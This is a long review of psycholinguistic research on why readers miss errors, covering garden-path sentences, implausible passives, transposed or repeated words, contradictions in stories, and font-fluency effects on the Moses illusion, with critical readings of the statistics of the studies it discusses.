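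In "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", readers at first think Anna is dressing the baby. Then they reach "spit up", which needs "the baby" as its subject. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence because its opening leads readers to an interpretation they later have to give up. To recover fully, readers must make the baby the subject of "spit up" and also stop treating it as the object of "dressed". The sentence then means that Anna was dressing herself.

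Christianson and colleagues suspected that many people understand the baby as the subject of "spit up" but still treat it as the object of "dressed". In five experiments, they showed students sentences of this kind, asked a yes-or-no question about each, and had them rate their confidence in every answer from 1 to 4.

One sentence was "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods", followed by "Did Bill hunt the deer?" The researchers counted "yes" as wrong because the sentence doesn't specify what Bill hunted. A reader who understood this might still guess that he hunted the deer, so the researchers included a version in which Bill hunts a pheasant while the deer runs into the woods. Among 36 students who read at their own pace, 28.6% of the answers to the garden-path version were a wrong "yes", compared with 10.7% for the pheasant version. When "that was brown and graceful" followed "the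 deer", the figures rose to 43.7% and 16.3%. The extra words keep readers committed to the wrong analysis for longer, which seems to make it harder to give up.

Another experiment tested whether readers repair these sentences at all. After reading "As Harry chewed the steak that was brown and juicy fell to the floor", students answered wrongly only 15% of the time when asked whether the steak fell. When asked whether Harry chewed the steak, they wrongly said "yes" 73.3% of the time. Most of them had therefore made the steak the subject of "fell" but still thought Harry chewed it. Much of the 73.3% was ordinary guesswork, though, because students still said "yes" 50.8% of the time when the researchers removed the garden path by reversing the clauses ("The steak that was brown and juicy fell to the floor as Harry chewed").

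Verbs like "dress" and "bathe" avoid this problem. Someone who hunts must be hunting something, and it could be the deer. But if Anna dressed and the sentence names no one else as the object, she dressed herself. The final two experiments compared such verbs with verbs like "hunt" and "write". Sixteen students took part in each experiment, and every percentage in the table is based on 96 answers.

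| Version of the sentence | Wrong "yes", verbs like "dress" | Wrong "yes", verbs like "hunt" |
|---|---|---|
| Garden path | 65.6% | 75.0% |
| Same sentence with the clauses reversed | 12.5% | 49.0% |
| Garden path (new group of students) | 57.3% | 71.9% |
| Same sentence with a comma after the first verb | 11.5% | 41.7% |

With "dress", most of the errors disappear when there is no garden path, so they must come from the initial misreading. The leading question ("Did Anna dress the baby?") can't be the main cause either, because students answered it correctly almost nine times out of ten when the sentence had a comma. Students took about a second longer to read the sentences without a comma, which suggests that they noticed a difficulty. But as with the contradictions in Glenberg's experiment, their confidence didn't indicate whether they had understood. They were as confident in their wrong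 answers about Anna as in their right ones (3.14 and 3.12 on average).

Most editors would insert the comma, and readers rarely misunderstand the sentences when it is there, which also limits what these experiments imply about ordinary documents. The more general lesson may be about how to test comprehension. Christianson and colleagues point out that they would have concluded that students understood the sentences if they had asked only whether the steak was juicy, or whether it fell.

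Researchers disagree about what remains unrepaired. Christianson and colleagues favour the view that readers never finish building the correct grammatical structure. They argue that if two complete structures competed, readers should usually answer from the more recent one and feel less sure of their answers. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013), in *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*, used eye tracking to separate a failure to build the right structure from other kinds of incomplete repair. They attribute the errors to competition between structures, so that a reader can build the correct one and still answer from the wrong one.

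### Implausible passives and the survivors of a crash

Garden-path sentences are unusually awkward, but people also misinterpret short sentences with only one possible analysis. Ferreira and Stacey played people four sentences: "The dog bit the man", "The man bit the dog", "The man was bitten by the dog" and "The dog was bitten by the man". According to Christianson and colleagues, listeners tended to misinterpret the last one as saying that the dog bit the man.

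In *The misinterpretation of noncanonical sentences* (2003), Ferreira had listeners name either the doer of the action or the one acted on. On average, they were right 93.5% of the time after active sentences and 81.5% after passive ones. Implausible passives were the main source of difficulty.

Ferreira attributes the errors to two shortcuts that people use alongside a slower analysis of the grammar. The first is to assume that the first noun names the doer, as it does in most English sentences. The second is to assume that the sentence describes a likely event. For "The man bit the dog", the first shortcut gives the right answer and the second gives the wrong one. For "The man was bitten by the dog", the first is wrong and the second is right. Both are wrong only for "The dog was bitten by the man", where readers have to rely on the grammar to tell who did the biting. *Examining The Competing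 Interpretations Hypothesis in the Comprehension of Noncanonical Structures* (Chantavarin, 2021) found that people misread passives more often when the alternative meaning was more plausible, but only under some conditions.

Barton and Sanford's question about where to bury the survivors of an air crash shows that people may also take in only part of a single word's meaning. The grammar is simple, and readers overlook the fact that survivors are alive, which is part of the word's meaning rather than something they had to learn about the world, as they had to learn about Noah. Most people caught the problem when the accident was a bicycle crash, so they could clearly use the word's full meaning. With the air crash, many seem to have accepted the word because it suited the scene.

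The partial matching proposed for the Moses illusion would produce the same result. Such errors should be easy to overlook in specialised documents, where nearly every word relates to the subject. In a hospital report, for example, "discharged" in place of "admitted" reverses the meaning of a sentence but sounds just as appropriate.

### Inferring what the writer meant

Good-enough processing makes these readers look a little lazy. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013) offer an account in which they are being sensible. Writers drop words and put them in the wrong order, and readers misperceive what is on the page. A reader who wants to know what the writer meant should therefore allow for slips. The best way to do this follows from Bayes' rule, a formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

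P(intended | seen) ∝ P(intended) × P(seen | intended)

The left side is the probability that the writer intended a particular message, given the words the reader sees. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(intended) is how likely anyone was to write that message, and P(seen | intended) is how likely that message was to end up as these words. Readers should replace the literal meaning with another if the other meaning is much more probable and a common slip could have produced the sentence.

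Gibson and his colleagues tested this with sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter". Literally, this means that the candle receives the daughter. But if the writer accidentally left out "to" before "the daughter", the intended meaning is that the daughter receives the candle. "The mother gave the daughter to the candle" has the same literal meaning, but there the writer would have to have added "to" by mistake, which people do less often than leaving it out.

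The table shows the calculation for both sentences, using invented numbers. The calculation assumes that writers drop a "to" in 1 of every 100 sentences and add an extra "to" in 1 of every 10,000, and that a writer who means something implausible always writes it correctly.

| Sentence | Share of intended messages that are implausible | Literal meaning | Repaired meaning | Probability of the repaired meaning |
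|---|---|---|---|---|
| "...gave the candle the daughter" | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 | 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999 | 91% |
| "...gave the daughter to the candle" | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 | 0.999 × 0.0001 = 0.0000999 | 9% |
| "...gave the candle the daughter" | 1 in 20 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 | 16% |

The last column is the repaired value divided by the sum of the repaired and literal values. In the first row, this is 0.00999 ÷ 0.01099.

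The experiments followed this pattern. People often understood the sentence with the missing "to" as if the word were there, but seldom ignored a "to" that shouldn't have been there. Plausibility alone doesn't easily explain this difference, because both sentences describe an equally absurd event. People also made fewer repairs when many of the other sentences in the experiment were implausible, as in the last row. Similarly, people caught distorted questions more often when there were more of them.

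However, the formula has separate base rates for strange claims and for slips. Readers should take an odd sentence literally if they expect strange claims, but repair it if they expect slips. In the first row, if writers dropped "to" five times as often, the probability of the repaired meaning would rise from 91% to 98%. A document full of typing errors could therefore make readers more forgiving of false statements.

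Inference can also lead readers to treat correct text as wrong. Huang and Staub (2021), in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions*, describe a study by Keshev and Meltzer-Asscher in which readers of Hebrew behaved as if a verb disagreed with its subject when it agreed. The verb was correct only if the sentence had a very unusual structure, and readers apparently found it more likely that the writer had made a mistake.

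The candle experiments don't prove that readers overlooked the missing word. After reading the sentence, people answered questions such as "Did the daughter receive something?" Huang and Staub note that someone who said "yes" may have noticed the missing word, worked out what the writer probably meant, and given the answer they thought the experimenter wanted.

The same reasoning could explain some of the wrong answers about Anna. If the writer meant "While Anna dressed the baby, he spit up on the bed" and dropped the word "he", then Anna did dress the baby. But readers inferring a missing word doesn't easily explain why the position of the noun mattered so much. Students answered wrongly 73.3% of the time with "the steak that was brown and juicy" and 50.8% of the time with "the brown and juicy steak", where the noun comes last and readers commit to the wrong analysis later. The errors may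 come both from misreadings that persist and from readers deliberately allowing for writers' slips.

### Repeated, missing and transposed words

Small errors in wording are a better test of whether readers repair text without noticing, because the experimenter can ask whether anything was wrong. Staub, Dodge and Cohen (2019) planted errors in sentences such as "Amanda jumped off the swing and landed on her feet" and recorded people's eye movements as they read. After each of the 36 critical sentences, they asked whether anything was wrong. They asked ordinary comprehension questions after the other 72 sentences, so that people would not treat the task as proofreading. In a similar experiment, Huang and Staub swapped neighbouring words, as in "The boy on sat the school bus".

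| Error | Noticed by adults |
|---|---|
| Repeated "the" ("off the the swing") | 46% |
| Missing "the" ("off swing") | 67% |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | about 86% |
| Repeated noun ("the swing swing") | about 90% |

The adults almost never objected to correct sentences, so they may have been cautious about reporting errors. But caution can't explain why they caught twice as many repeated nouns as repeated "the"s in the same session. Seven- and eight-year-olds who read the sentences reported an error in 18% of those with a repeated "the" and in 17% of the correct ones, so they couldn't detect this error, even though they read slowly and often looked directly at both words.

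Adults miss these errors even when their eyes don't skip a word. When they looked directly at both instances of "the", they noticed the repetition only 66% of the time. They also read the sentences in which they missed an error at a normal pace, so they weren't rushing. Slower readers noticed somewhat more errors than faster ones, but the correlations were modest (0.26 for repetitions, which was only marginally significant, and 0.34 for transpositions).

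Mirault and colleagues, who found that readers of French can miss swapped words, propose that people recognise several words at once and can lose track of their order. Huang and Staub doubt this. In a preliminary experiment, they showed sentences one word at a time, which fixes the order, and people still missed about 20% of the swaps. Recognising several words at once also wouldn't explain why readers fail to notice that a word has been left out.

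They prefer an explanation based on inference. A reader who sees "the the" may treat the second word as the first one seen again, because the eyes often take in a short word before landing on it. A repeated noun is harder to dismiss this way. But the eye movements don't fit the simplest version of this idea, in which readers perceive an error and then correct it. Readers who noticed a repeated "the" slowed down at it, but those who missed it spent no longer on either "the" than on the single one in a correct sentence. The same was true of swapped words.

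Huang and Staub therefore suggest that readers repair the word order before the error can slow them down. A reader of "The boy on sat the school bus" may recognise "on" without immediately fitting it into the sentence. Once the reader has also recognised "sat", they can put the two words in whichever order makes sense. The researchers haven't yet built a working model of this, and they accept that recordings of brain activity might show a reaction that eye movements don't.

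If this account is right, these readers differ from the students in Baker's 1979 study who could explain how they had resolved a confusing passage. Readers who repair a sentence this early have no memory of a problem to report, so asking them more pointed questions afterwards won't help.

### Mistakes made when answering

People who misreport who bit whom after reading "The dog was bitten by the man" may have understood the sentence and made the mistake later. Bader and Meng have argued since 2018 that readers follow the grammar correctly but then make a mistake when retrieving from memory who did what to whom, and they continue to study the source of such errors in *Processing noncanonical sentences* (2021). Riven (2017), in *The Metalinguistic Buffer Effect*, similarly argues that comprehension is good and only the later judgement is "good enough".

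One way to test this is to ask readers whether the same sentence is plausible. Those who took the dog to be the biter should say it is. Those who call it implausible must have understood it, at least at that moment. In *The source of misinterpretation effects*, Weiss, Bader and Meng report that implausible content and unusual word order reduced accuracy much more when people had to name the doer or the one acted on than when they had to judge plausibility, which agrees with earlier findings. This is encouraging for reviewers, whose job is closer to judging plausibility than to naming who did what. But judging plausibility helps only with errors that make a sentence absurd. If a report swaps the buyer and the seller of a company, both versions may be equally plausible.

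The dispute was still open in September 2026, when Arkhipova, Vasishth and Rabovsky presented *Event plausibility influences language comprehension in reversal anomalies* at the conference *Architectures and Mechanisms for Language Processing* (AMLaP). The paper defends the view that people misinterpret sentences while reading them. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 159 people who read German sentences word by word. Some sentences mentioned which surfer a shark had attacked, and others which shark a surfer had attacked. In both versions the object came first, and the form of the German articles showed who had attacked whom. After each sentence, participants named either the attacker or the victim.

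The researchers looked for a P600, an electrical brain response that appears roughly 600 milliseconds after a word and which they associate with reanalysing a sentence. When people later answered correctly, the sentences with reversed roles had produced a larger P600 than the plausible ones (an estimated increase of 0.86, with a 95% credible interval of 0.30 to 1.40). When people answered wrongly, the estimated increase was only 0.19 (−0.37 to 0.73). Since this difference appeared before anyone saw the question, Arkhipova and colleagues argue that answering the question can't have caused it.

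The evidence that readers who answered correctly showed the response is stronger than the evidence that the others didn't. The data were 24 times as probable if the first group had the response as if it didn't, but only about three times as probable if the second group had no response as if it had one. The two intervals also overlap, and the abstract doesn't directly compare right and wrong answers. Attention could also explain the difference, since a reader who is concentrating may respond more strongly to an odd sentence and also remember it better. In that case, Bader and Meng could still be right that memory determines the answer.

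Weiss and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 people reading German sentences such as "It is said that the mistake corrected the teacher". Readers spent longer on implausible sentences and on those with the object first, before they knew which question was coming. The researchers conclude that people generally notice that something is odd. However, when a sentence was both implausible and object-first, readers who later answered correctly had spent longer on it than those who answered wrongly. The researchers report this difference in their abstract, but also conclude there that reading times don't reliably predict accuracy. If the sentences were evenly divided between conditions, only about 256 readings were of this type, too few to establish whether reading time predicts accuracy for such sentences.

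In this experiment, the sentence stayed on the screen while people answered, so forgetting it is a poor explanation for the remaining mistakes, although memory may still matter when a sentence disappears. People who answered wrongly tended to look back at the first noun, whether or not they could find the answer there. They were using a version of Ferreira's first-noun shortcut, but at least partly after reading the sentence and seeing the question.

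## Readers who slow down at a contradiction but do not report it

Readers also slow down when a sentence that makes sense on its own conflicts with something they read much earlier. Psychologists call the extra time the consistency effect, and they often cite experiments that Albrecht and O'Brien published in 1993. The card game story that Frick and Schüler used comes from this line of research. A consistent version of the story changes one word, so that the men in the park are playing chess. Both versions continue with a passage about other things, which averages 69 words across the set of stories, and then the same sentence, in which a character called Arthur wants to go back to the chess game. Any difference in reading time for that sentence must therefore come from what readers remember about the earlier game. They typically take longer when the men were playing cards, and they often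 take longer over the next sentence too, although nothing is wrong with it.

Readers slow down only briefly at a contradiction. van Moort, Koornneef and colleagues (2022), in *Validation Processes and Reading Purpose*, measured the delay by having 120 Dutch-speaking students read 40 texts about well-known history, one sentence at a time. In a text about raising money for the Statue of Liberty, some versions suggest the project will fail and others say the statue is ready to ship. The target sentence then states that France did or did not deliver it. Students spent an average of 2.71 seconds on target sentences that clashed with the earlier text and 2.49 seconds on those that fitted it. They spent 2.77 seconds on false target sentences and 2.44 on true ones. The 0.22-second delay for sentences that clashed with the text is far smaller than the three extra seconds that Baker and Anderson's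 students spent on a contradictory main point, perhaps because the earlier text about the statue only casts doubt on the target sentence.

Any difficulty slows reading, so a delay doesn't show that readers have judged a sentence to be wrong. Wertgen and Richter (2020), in *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information*, describe a more direct test of this judgement. People read true or false sentences and also do an unrelated task, such as judging the colour of a word. If they automatically decide whether a sentence is true, the decision should interfere with their response to the other task. Several experiments have found this interference, including some in which the other task required no evaluation.

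### Three overlapping stages

O'Brien and Cook explain the consistency effect with the RI-Val model, named after its three stages of resonance, integration and validation. It builds on Kintsch's construction-integration model, which had no validation step.

Suppose a reader has read that the men are playing cards and now reaches Arthur's wish to go back to the chess game. In the resonance stage, the words "chess game" effortlessly activate whatever resembles them in memory. This can include general knowledge, such as boards and pieces, and parts of the story, such as the men at their table and the cards. In the integration stage, the reader links the new sentence to this material. The chess game and the card game in the park are both games that Arthur knows about, so the reader takes them to be the same one. The validation stage compares the features of the linked ideas. Most match, but one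 game has cards and the other has chess pieces.

Each stage starts once the previous one has produced enough to work on, and all three then run in parallel until they finish. Readers move on once a sentence seems to make enough sense, even if the stages are still running. O'Brien and Cook call this point the coherence threshold. If a reader passes it before the mismatch has registered, the disruption comes during the next sentence. This would explain why people slow down at a sentence that has nothing wrong with it.

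How long the disruption lasts may depend on the kind of error. In the experiment with the Statue of Liberty, readers spent 0.21 seconds longer on the next sentence after a false statement, but only 0.07 seconds longer after one that clashed with the earlier text. According to Wertgen and Richter, readers in an earlier experiment in *Validation* (van Moort, Koornneef and van den Broek, 2018) slowed down on the next sentence only after false statements. False statements therefore seem to disturb readers for longer, though the comparison isn't quite fair when they are completely false and the statements that clash with the text are merely surprising.

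On the RI-Val account, readers can miss a contradiction if the cards never come back to mind, because they then have nothing to compare with the chess game. They can also miss it if the two ideas share so many features that they pass as a match, as Moses and Noah do. Neither failure explains why someone would slow down and still report nothing. A second model, by Richter and his colleagues, allows for this by separating two steps. The first, epistemic monitoring, is a fast and routine check like the one in RI-Val. The second, epistemic elaboration, is a deliberate attempt to resolve the problem, which readers make only if they are motivated and have attention to spare. A reader who slows down at the chess game and says nothing has completed the first step but not the second. The model describes this behavior well, but Frick and Schüler consider it an open question when readers become aware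 of the result of the first step.

### The same facts as direct questions

In *Text validation*, Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit compared slowing with reporting in three experiments. In the first, people read stories at their own pace. Some stories contained a conspicuous clash between two concepts, and in others a character's behavior contradicted an established trait. Readers slowed down at the conflicting sentence and the one after it. In the second experiment, people judged whether the target sentences were consistent, and they overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. In the third, the researchers turned the target sentences into explicit questions. For the story about the park, they could have asked whether the men were playing chess. People did about as well on the inconsistent items as on the consistent ones.

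The third result makes it unlikely that readers never took in the first statement, that they had forgotten it by the time they needed it, or that the conflicts were too subtle to recognise. Any of these would also have led to wrong answers to the questions. The researchers conclude that people in the second experiment overlooked conflicts between facts they had stored and knew.

The result leaves two other explanations open. The first is that readers may have had the cards in memory all along but not recalled them when they read the sentence about Arthur's wishes, which presupposes the game. With a direct question, they know which fact to look up. The second is response bias. Judging mostly sound sentences makes readers reluctant to object, as the estimates for Frick and Schüler's readers suggested, but answering a question that could equally well have either answer doesn't. Switching to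 questions could therefore improve performance a good deal without making conflicts easier to notice.

It is also unclear whether the readers who slow down are the ones who notice nothing, because the first experiment measured an average delay in ordinary reading and the second counted judgements in a different task. An average delay of 0.2 seconds could mean that every reader slowed down by 0.2 seconds, including those who would have missed the contradiction. It could also mean that half of them noticed it and slowed down by 0.4 seconds while the other half read on at full speed, in which case no one would have detected it unconsciously.

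To decide between these possibilities, researchers have to look at reading times for only the errors that people missed. Williams, Cook and O'Brien (2018) put distortions like the one about Moses into stories. According to Wertgen and Richter's summary, even the distortions that readers did not detect consistently disrupted their reading. Huang and Staub, however, found that readers who missed a small error of wording, a repeated "the", spent no extra time on it. Both findings can be right, since readers may drop the extra "the" before they have worked out what the sentence means, whereas a wrong name becomes part of the meaning and can conflict with what they know. Frick and Schüler also cite research by Tibken and colleagues in which reading times were only weakly related to explicit identification of inconsistencies. Some readers evidently react to errors of meaning without noticing them,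 but researchers can't tell how many from the average delay.

### Adding a picture of the conflicting fact

If readers register contradictions that they don't report, they might report more of them when the first statement is more vivid. Frick and Schüler tested this by adding drawings to stories. In their first experiment, half of the stories had three pictures, one of which showed the critical fact, such as men sitting round a table with playing cards. The pictures made almost no difference, as readers caught 58% of the contradictions in illustrated stories and 56% in the others.

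The pictures may have improved memory, however. On the memory test after the stories, 74% of answers about illustrated contradictory stories gave the fact that came first, compared with 66% for contradictory stories without pictures. Remembering the first statement better apparently didn't help people notice that a later one contradicted it. Few readers seem to have reconciled the statements by assuming both were true, since only 9% to 12% of answers named both games.

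Readers might have ignored pictures that only repeated the text. In the second experiment, with 276 people, some stories therefore mentioned only "a game", and only the picture showed that the men were playing cards. The later sentence about chess then conflicted only with the picture. Some participants said afterwards that they hadn't been sure whether pictures counted. The third experiment, with 233 people, cleared this up with a worked example of a picture that conflicted with a sentence. The table shows how often people called the later sentence inconsistent.

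| What the story gave earlier | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| "A game", no picture | 25% | 27% |
| "A game", with a picture of a card game | 42% | 56% |
| "A card game", no picture | 62% | 65% |
| "A card game", with a picture of it | 61% | 68% |

People used the pictures, and used them more when the instructions clearly told them to. But they still caught fewer conflicts between a picture and a sentence than between two sentences. Frick and Schüler suggest that comparing a picture with a sentence takes more mental effort, or that readers trust text more than pictures.

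The paper gives too little attention to the first row of the table, where people objected to the chess game about a quarter of the time although nothing had contradicted it. They may have objected because the story had never mentioned one. If so, the picture by itself added only 17 percentage points in the second experiment and 29 in the third. Chess had not come up before in the contradictory stories either, so some of the 62% who objected may have been reacting to an unfamiliar detail without remembering the cards. The false-alarm rate of 4% to 5% in the first experiment doesn't account for such objections, because it came from stories that had already mentioned chess. It may therefore make readers look better at recognising contradictions than they were.

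Since disruption often continues into the next sentence, some readers may also have noticed the problem too late to report it. In the first experiment, readers objected to the following sentence 4% to 5% of the time after a contradiction and 1% of the time otherwise. This is little sign of late detection, but readers who noticed late may not have objected, because the following sentence was harmless and they had no key for correcting their previous answer. Frick and Schüler recommend testing readers after a delay.

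### Errors in asides and in things taken for granted

Linda Baker gave college students a passage that included a false statement made in passing. One sentence began "As governor of Montana, Ronald Reagan" and went on to describe how he invited legislators to his home. Only 24% of the students marked the error when asked to underline anything hard to understand, and 51% did when they knew that some facts would conflict with their knowledge. Most of the students knew that Reagan had been governor of California.

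Baker and Wagner (1987), in *Evaluating information for truthfulness*, suspected that the error's position was partly responsible, because the phrase about Montana only describes the person the sentence is about. They recorded 64 sentences and had 32 students judge each one true or false. In one version of a sentence about the liver, the main clause made the false claim that only humans have one, and a remark about heavy drinking stood between commas. In the other version, the remark about drinking was the main clause and the false claim was the aside. Students caught 89% of the errors in main clauses and 81% of those in asides. The difference can't easily be explained by students being more willing to answer "false" for one type of error, because each of these sentences had both a main clause and an aside, and the students didn't know in advance which might be false.

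The asides always came in the middle of a sentence, so students might have attended less to the middle than to the end. To test this in their experiment with written paragraphs, Baker and Wagner joined the same pairs of facts with "and" for some readers, which made the two facts equally important. For those readers, an error's position made no difference to how often they caught it. Readers had also taken in the asides, because on a later multiple-choice test of what the paragraphs had said, they recognised about 90% of the false statements, whichever clause had contained them. They usually knew enough to reject a false statement, but were less likely to question one made in an aside.

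Readers also react to an error when a sentence presupposes it by presenting it as given information. In *Validating presupposed versus focused text information*, Singer, Solar and Spear (2017) used stories that introduced either a truck or a bus and later had a character say or think something about the truck. The wording presented the truck as either given or new information. When the story had introduced a bus, readers slowed down by similar amounts in both cases, across different grammatical constructions and distances between the two mentions. The last of the four experiments always presented the truck as given information but varied the verb, using either verbs like "know", which imply that what follows is true, or verbs like "think", which don't. The effect of the mismatch depended on the verb in much the same way as it had for new information in earlier research.

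Together, the two studies suggest that readers are less likely to object to an error when it is in the background, even though they still react to it. The results of asking direct questions fit this idea, since a question brings the doubtful fact into the foreground. But the studies used different errors as well as different measures. Baker and Wagner's sentences conflicted with general knowledge, while the truck conflicted with the story, and an aside isn't quite the same as a presupposition. Measuring both reading times and objections for the same sentences would be a firmer test.

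Glenberg's results seem to contradict this pattern, because his students caught more contradictions when the wrong information was presented as given. According to Baker and Wagner, the results differ because the phrase "this stability" sent Glenberg's readers back to the conflicting sentence, while readers of the sentence about the liver had no earlier sentence to check and had to compare the claim with general knowledge.

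On this explanation, presenting information as given discourages readers from questioning it, but can also make them search the text for its source. That search helps only with internal inconsistencies. The explanation is sensible, but the truck stories offer it little support. The truck conflicted with earlier text, as Glenberg's endings did, yet readers slowed down no more when the truck was given information than when it was new. The advantage Glenberg found for given information may instead come partly from his materials, in which the contradictions presented as new were also easier to explain away.

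### Reading to remember

If validation is automatic, a reader's purpose should affect it very little. Van Moort and colleagues tested this by telling some students just to read the texts attentively and others to memorise them for a test the next day. The researchers expected the students who were memorising to react more strongly to inconsistencies.

Students who were memorising read more slowly, taking 2.72 seconds over the target sentence while the others took 2.49. A conflict with the earlier text delayed them by 0.24 seconds and the others by 0.19. For false statements, the delays were 0.36 and 0.29 seconds. These differences between the groups are small compared with the 0.23-second difference in their overall pace. Neither was statistically significant, although the one for false statements was fairly close (p = 0.067). The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that studying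 makes readers more sensitive to errors, but it can't exclude a small effect.

The students' working memory capacity didn't reliably predict how much an inconsistency slowed them at the target sentence. False statements (external inconsistencies) slowed students more when less of the text was new to them, as one would expect if readers check statements against what they know.

The next day, everyone took a recognition test on the texts. For target statements that had fitted the earlier text, readers who had been memorising got about 80% right and the others about 70%. For statements that had clashed with it, the two groups scored 70% and 69%, so the extra effort improved memory only for statements that fitted. Van Moort and colleagues suggest that a reader's purpose affects what happens after they register a conflict, such as how well they connect the statement to the rest of the text.

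Purpose may matter more when it changes how much sense readers demand of a text. According to the abstract of Williams's (2015) master's thesis, *Processing Semantic Anomalies*, false information disrupted readers sooner when one experiment raised their standard of coherence, and later or not at all when another experiment lowered it. This agrees with RI-Val, in which a reader who demands less moves on before validation has had much effect. If van Moort's students had raised their coherence threshold to memorise the texts, more of the disruption should have come on the target sentence and less on the next one. They showed no such shift. They may have taken longer because they were rehearsing the material, which someone can do without asking whether it makes sense.

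### Experts who get a fact wrong

Readers may also take into account who is making a claim. Wertgen and Richter wrote 36 short stories in which a character states a fact that is either true or plainly false. One story describes Sandra as knowing either a lot about astronomy or almost nothing, before she tells her children at a planetarium that the biggest planet in the solar system is Jupiter or, in the false version, the sun.

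In the first experiment, 34 students rated the plausibility of the statements from 1 to 7. They found true statements more plausible from an expert (5.72) than from a character who knew little (5.00), but false statements slightly less plausible from the expert (2.41, compared with 2.72). Another 29 students rated how credible the characters were, and relied more on whether a statement was true than on whether the character was an expert. Making a true statement instead of a false one raised the rating by about 2.1 points, while expertise raised it by about 1.4.

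The second experiment measured reading times and found a similar pattern for false statements. Readers took longer over a false statement, and over the sentence after it, when an expert made the statement. They expected an expert to be right, so the mistake conflicted with the story as well as with their knowledge.

Wertgen and Richter review experiments by Foy and colleagues in which a reliable source had the opposite effect. A guest at a party announced that there were wolves in the yard, and people read implausible claims like this faster when the guest was sober than when the guest had taken drugs. The difference probably depends on what readers can check. They know that the sun isn't a planet, no matter who says it is, but they don't know what is in the yard and can only judge whether the guest is reliable. A credible source may therefore make it easier to accept a false statement that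 readers can't check, but make a mistake more jarring to readers who know the facts.

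## Whether easy reading hides errors

A mistake may also be harder to notice when the text around it is easy to read. Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easy a text feels to read or understand. The ease can come from clear print, familiar content, or smooth, well-organised prose. A faded photocopy of a well-written report has good prose but poor print. The best-known experiment on fluency and missed errors varied the print, and much of the research on fluency and perceived truth has varied familiarity. People who worry about fluent machine-written documents are mostly thinking of the prose.

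### The Moses question in a hard-to-read font

Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, printed the question about Moses and the Ark in either black Arial or grey Brush Script, a font that imitates handwriting. Ten other students had rated how easy a sample sentence was to read, five in each font. On a scale from 1 to 7, Arial averaged 6.8 and Brush Script 4.2, so Brush Script was only moderately hard to read.

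The 32 undergraduates in the first experiment answered two questions. The first contained no error and asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. The second was about Moses. The instructions warned that some questions might be faulty and told students to write "can't say" for those. A second experiment, with 60 students, replaced the Moses question with one asking what swallowed Joshua (in the Bible, Jonah is swallowed).

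| Experiment and font | Illusory answer | "Can't say" to the distorted question | Correctly named Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moses, Arial | 15 of 17 (88%) | 1 (6%) | 15 (88%) |
| Moses, Brush Script | 8 of 15 (53%) | 6 (40%) | 8 (53%) |
| Joshua, Arial | 14 of 30 (47%) | 7 (23%) | 19 (63%) |
| Joshua, Brush Script | 7 of 30 (23%) | 12 (40%) | 15 (50%) |

The hard-to-read font reduced illusory answers in both experiments, but it also made students worse at the easy question about Switzerland. Across both questions, students in the first experiment answered 47% correctly with either font. In the second, they answered 43% correctly with Arial and 45% with Brush Script.

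Song and Schwarz attribute both changes to how familiar the question feels. People know that familiar material is easy to read, so they assume that easy text is familiar, even when only the print makes it easy. If a question feels familiar, they trust the first answer that comes to mind. A hard font makes them doubt that answer, which helps when it is wrong ("two") but hurts when it is right ("Switzerland"). Song and Schwarz reject the simpler explanation that people pay more attention to print they have to decipher, because closer attention shouldn't make anyone worse at naming Switzerland.

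That argument depends on the Switzerland result, which was statistically significant in the first experiment and in the two experiments combined, but not in the second alone. In the first experiment, four of the fifteen students with the hard font named some other country, compared with one of the seventeen with Arial. Someone who had only begun to doubt "Switzerland" might well write "don't know". Naming the wrong country looks more like ignorance, and in groups this small, chance could easily have put a few more students who didn't know the answer in the hard-font group.

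The evidence for the drop in illusory answers isn't very strong either. Song and Schwarz report p values below 0.02 for Moses and 0.04 for Joshua. A standard test of two proportions on the same counts gives about 0.03 and 0.06. With that test, one more answer of "two" from the students who read Brush Script would have raised the Moses p value above 0.05 as well.

### Two attempts to repeat the result

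Many later papers, including *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, cite the font effect as established. But Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) report in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* that two of them tried to reproduce the effect with the Moses question and failed.

Kwon (2024), in *Replication of Study 1 by Song & Schwartz (2008, Social Cognition)*, had more success. Kwon and three fellow students followed the original closely and planned their main analysis in advance, though their project was not peer reviewed. They estimated that the original experiment had only a 59% chance of detecting its own effect, and recruited 52 people online to raise that to 80%. They also asked participants whether Moses or Noah built the Ark, and excluded one person who didn't know. They reported illusory answers from 23 of 25 people with Arial (92%) and 18 of 26 with Brush Script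 (69%) (p = 0.04).

This result depends on how the analysis treated one excluded participant. The published code leaves that person out of the total of 25 but not out of the count of people who answered "2". If the participant answered "2", the Arial figure should be 22 of 25, and p rises to about 0.10. Otherwise, the figures are correct.

Results on the other measures were mixed. One person who read Arial and three who read Brush Script wrote "can't say", which was not a significant difference. When the students also counted answers such as a remark that Moses didn't build the Ark, the numbers were one and seven, a significant difference. On the question about Switzerland, 50% answered correctly in Arial and 58% in Brush Script, which was not a significant difference. So even if Kwon's main result is right, it doesn't support the finding that Song and Schwarz used to rule out extra attention.

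### Hard fonts and reasoning problems

Researchers have tested hard fonts much more thoroughly on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three maths problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Like the question about Moses, each problem quickly brings to mind a wrong answer that people would correct if they checked it.

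In 2007, Alter, Oppenheimer and their colleagues gave the three-problem Cognitive Reflection Test to 40 Princeton students. Those who read it in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45 problems on average, and those who read it in a normal font solved 1.90. Meyer and colleagues later pooled this experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of 7,367 people. The averages were 1.42 with the hard-to-read font and 1.43 with the normal one, and the 95% confidence interval for the hard-to-read font's effect ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers to 0.05 more. Only the original experiment had found a significant benefit.

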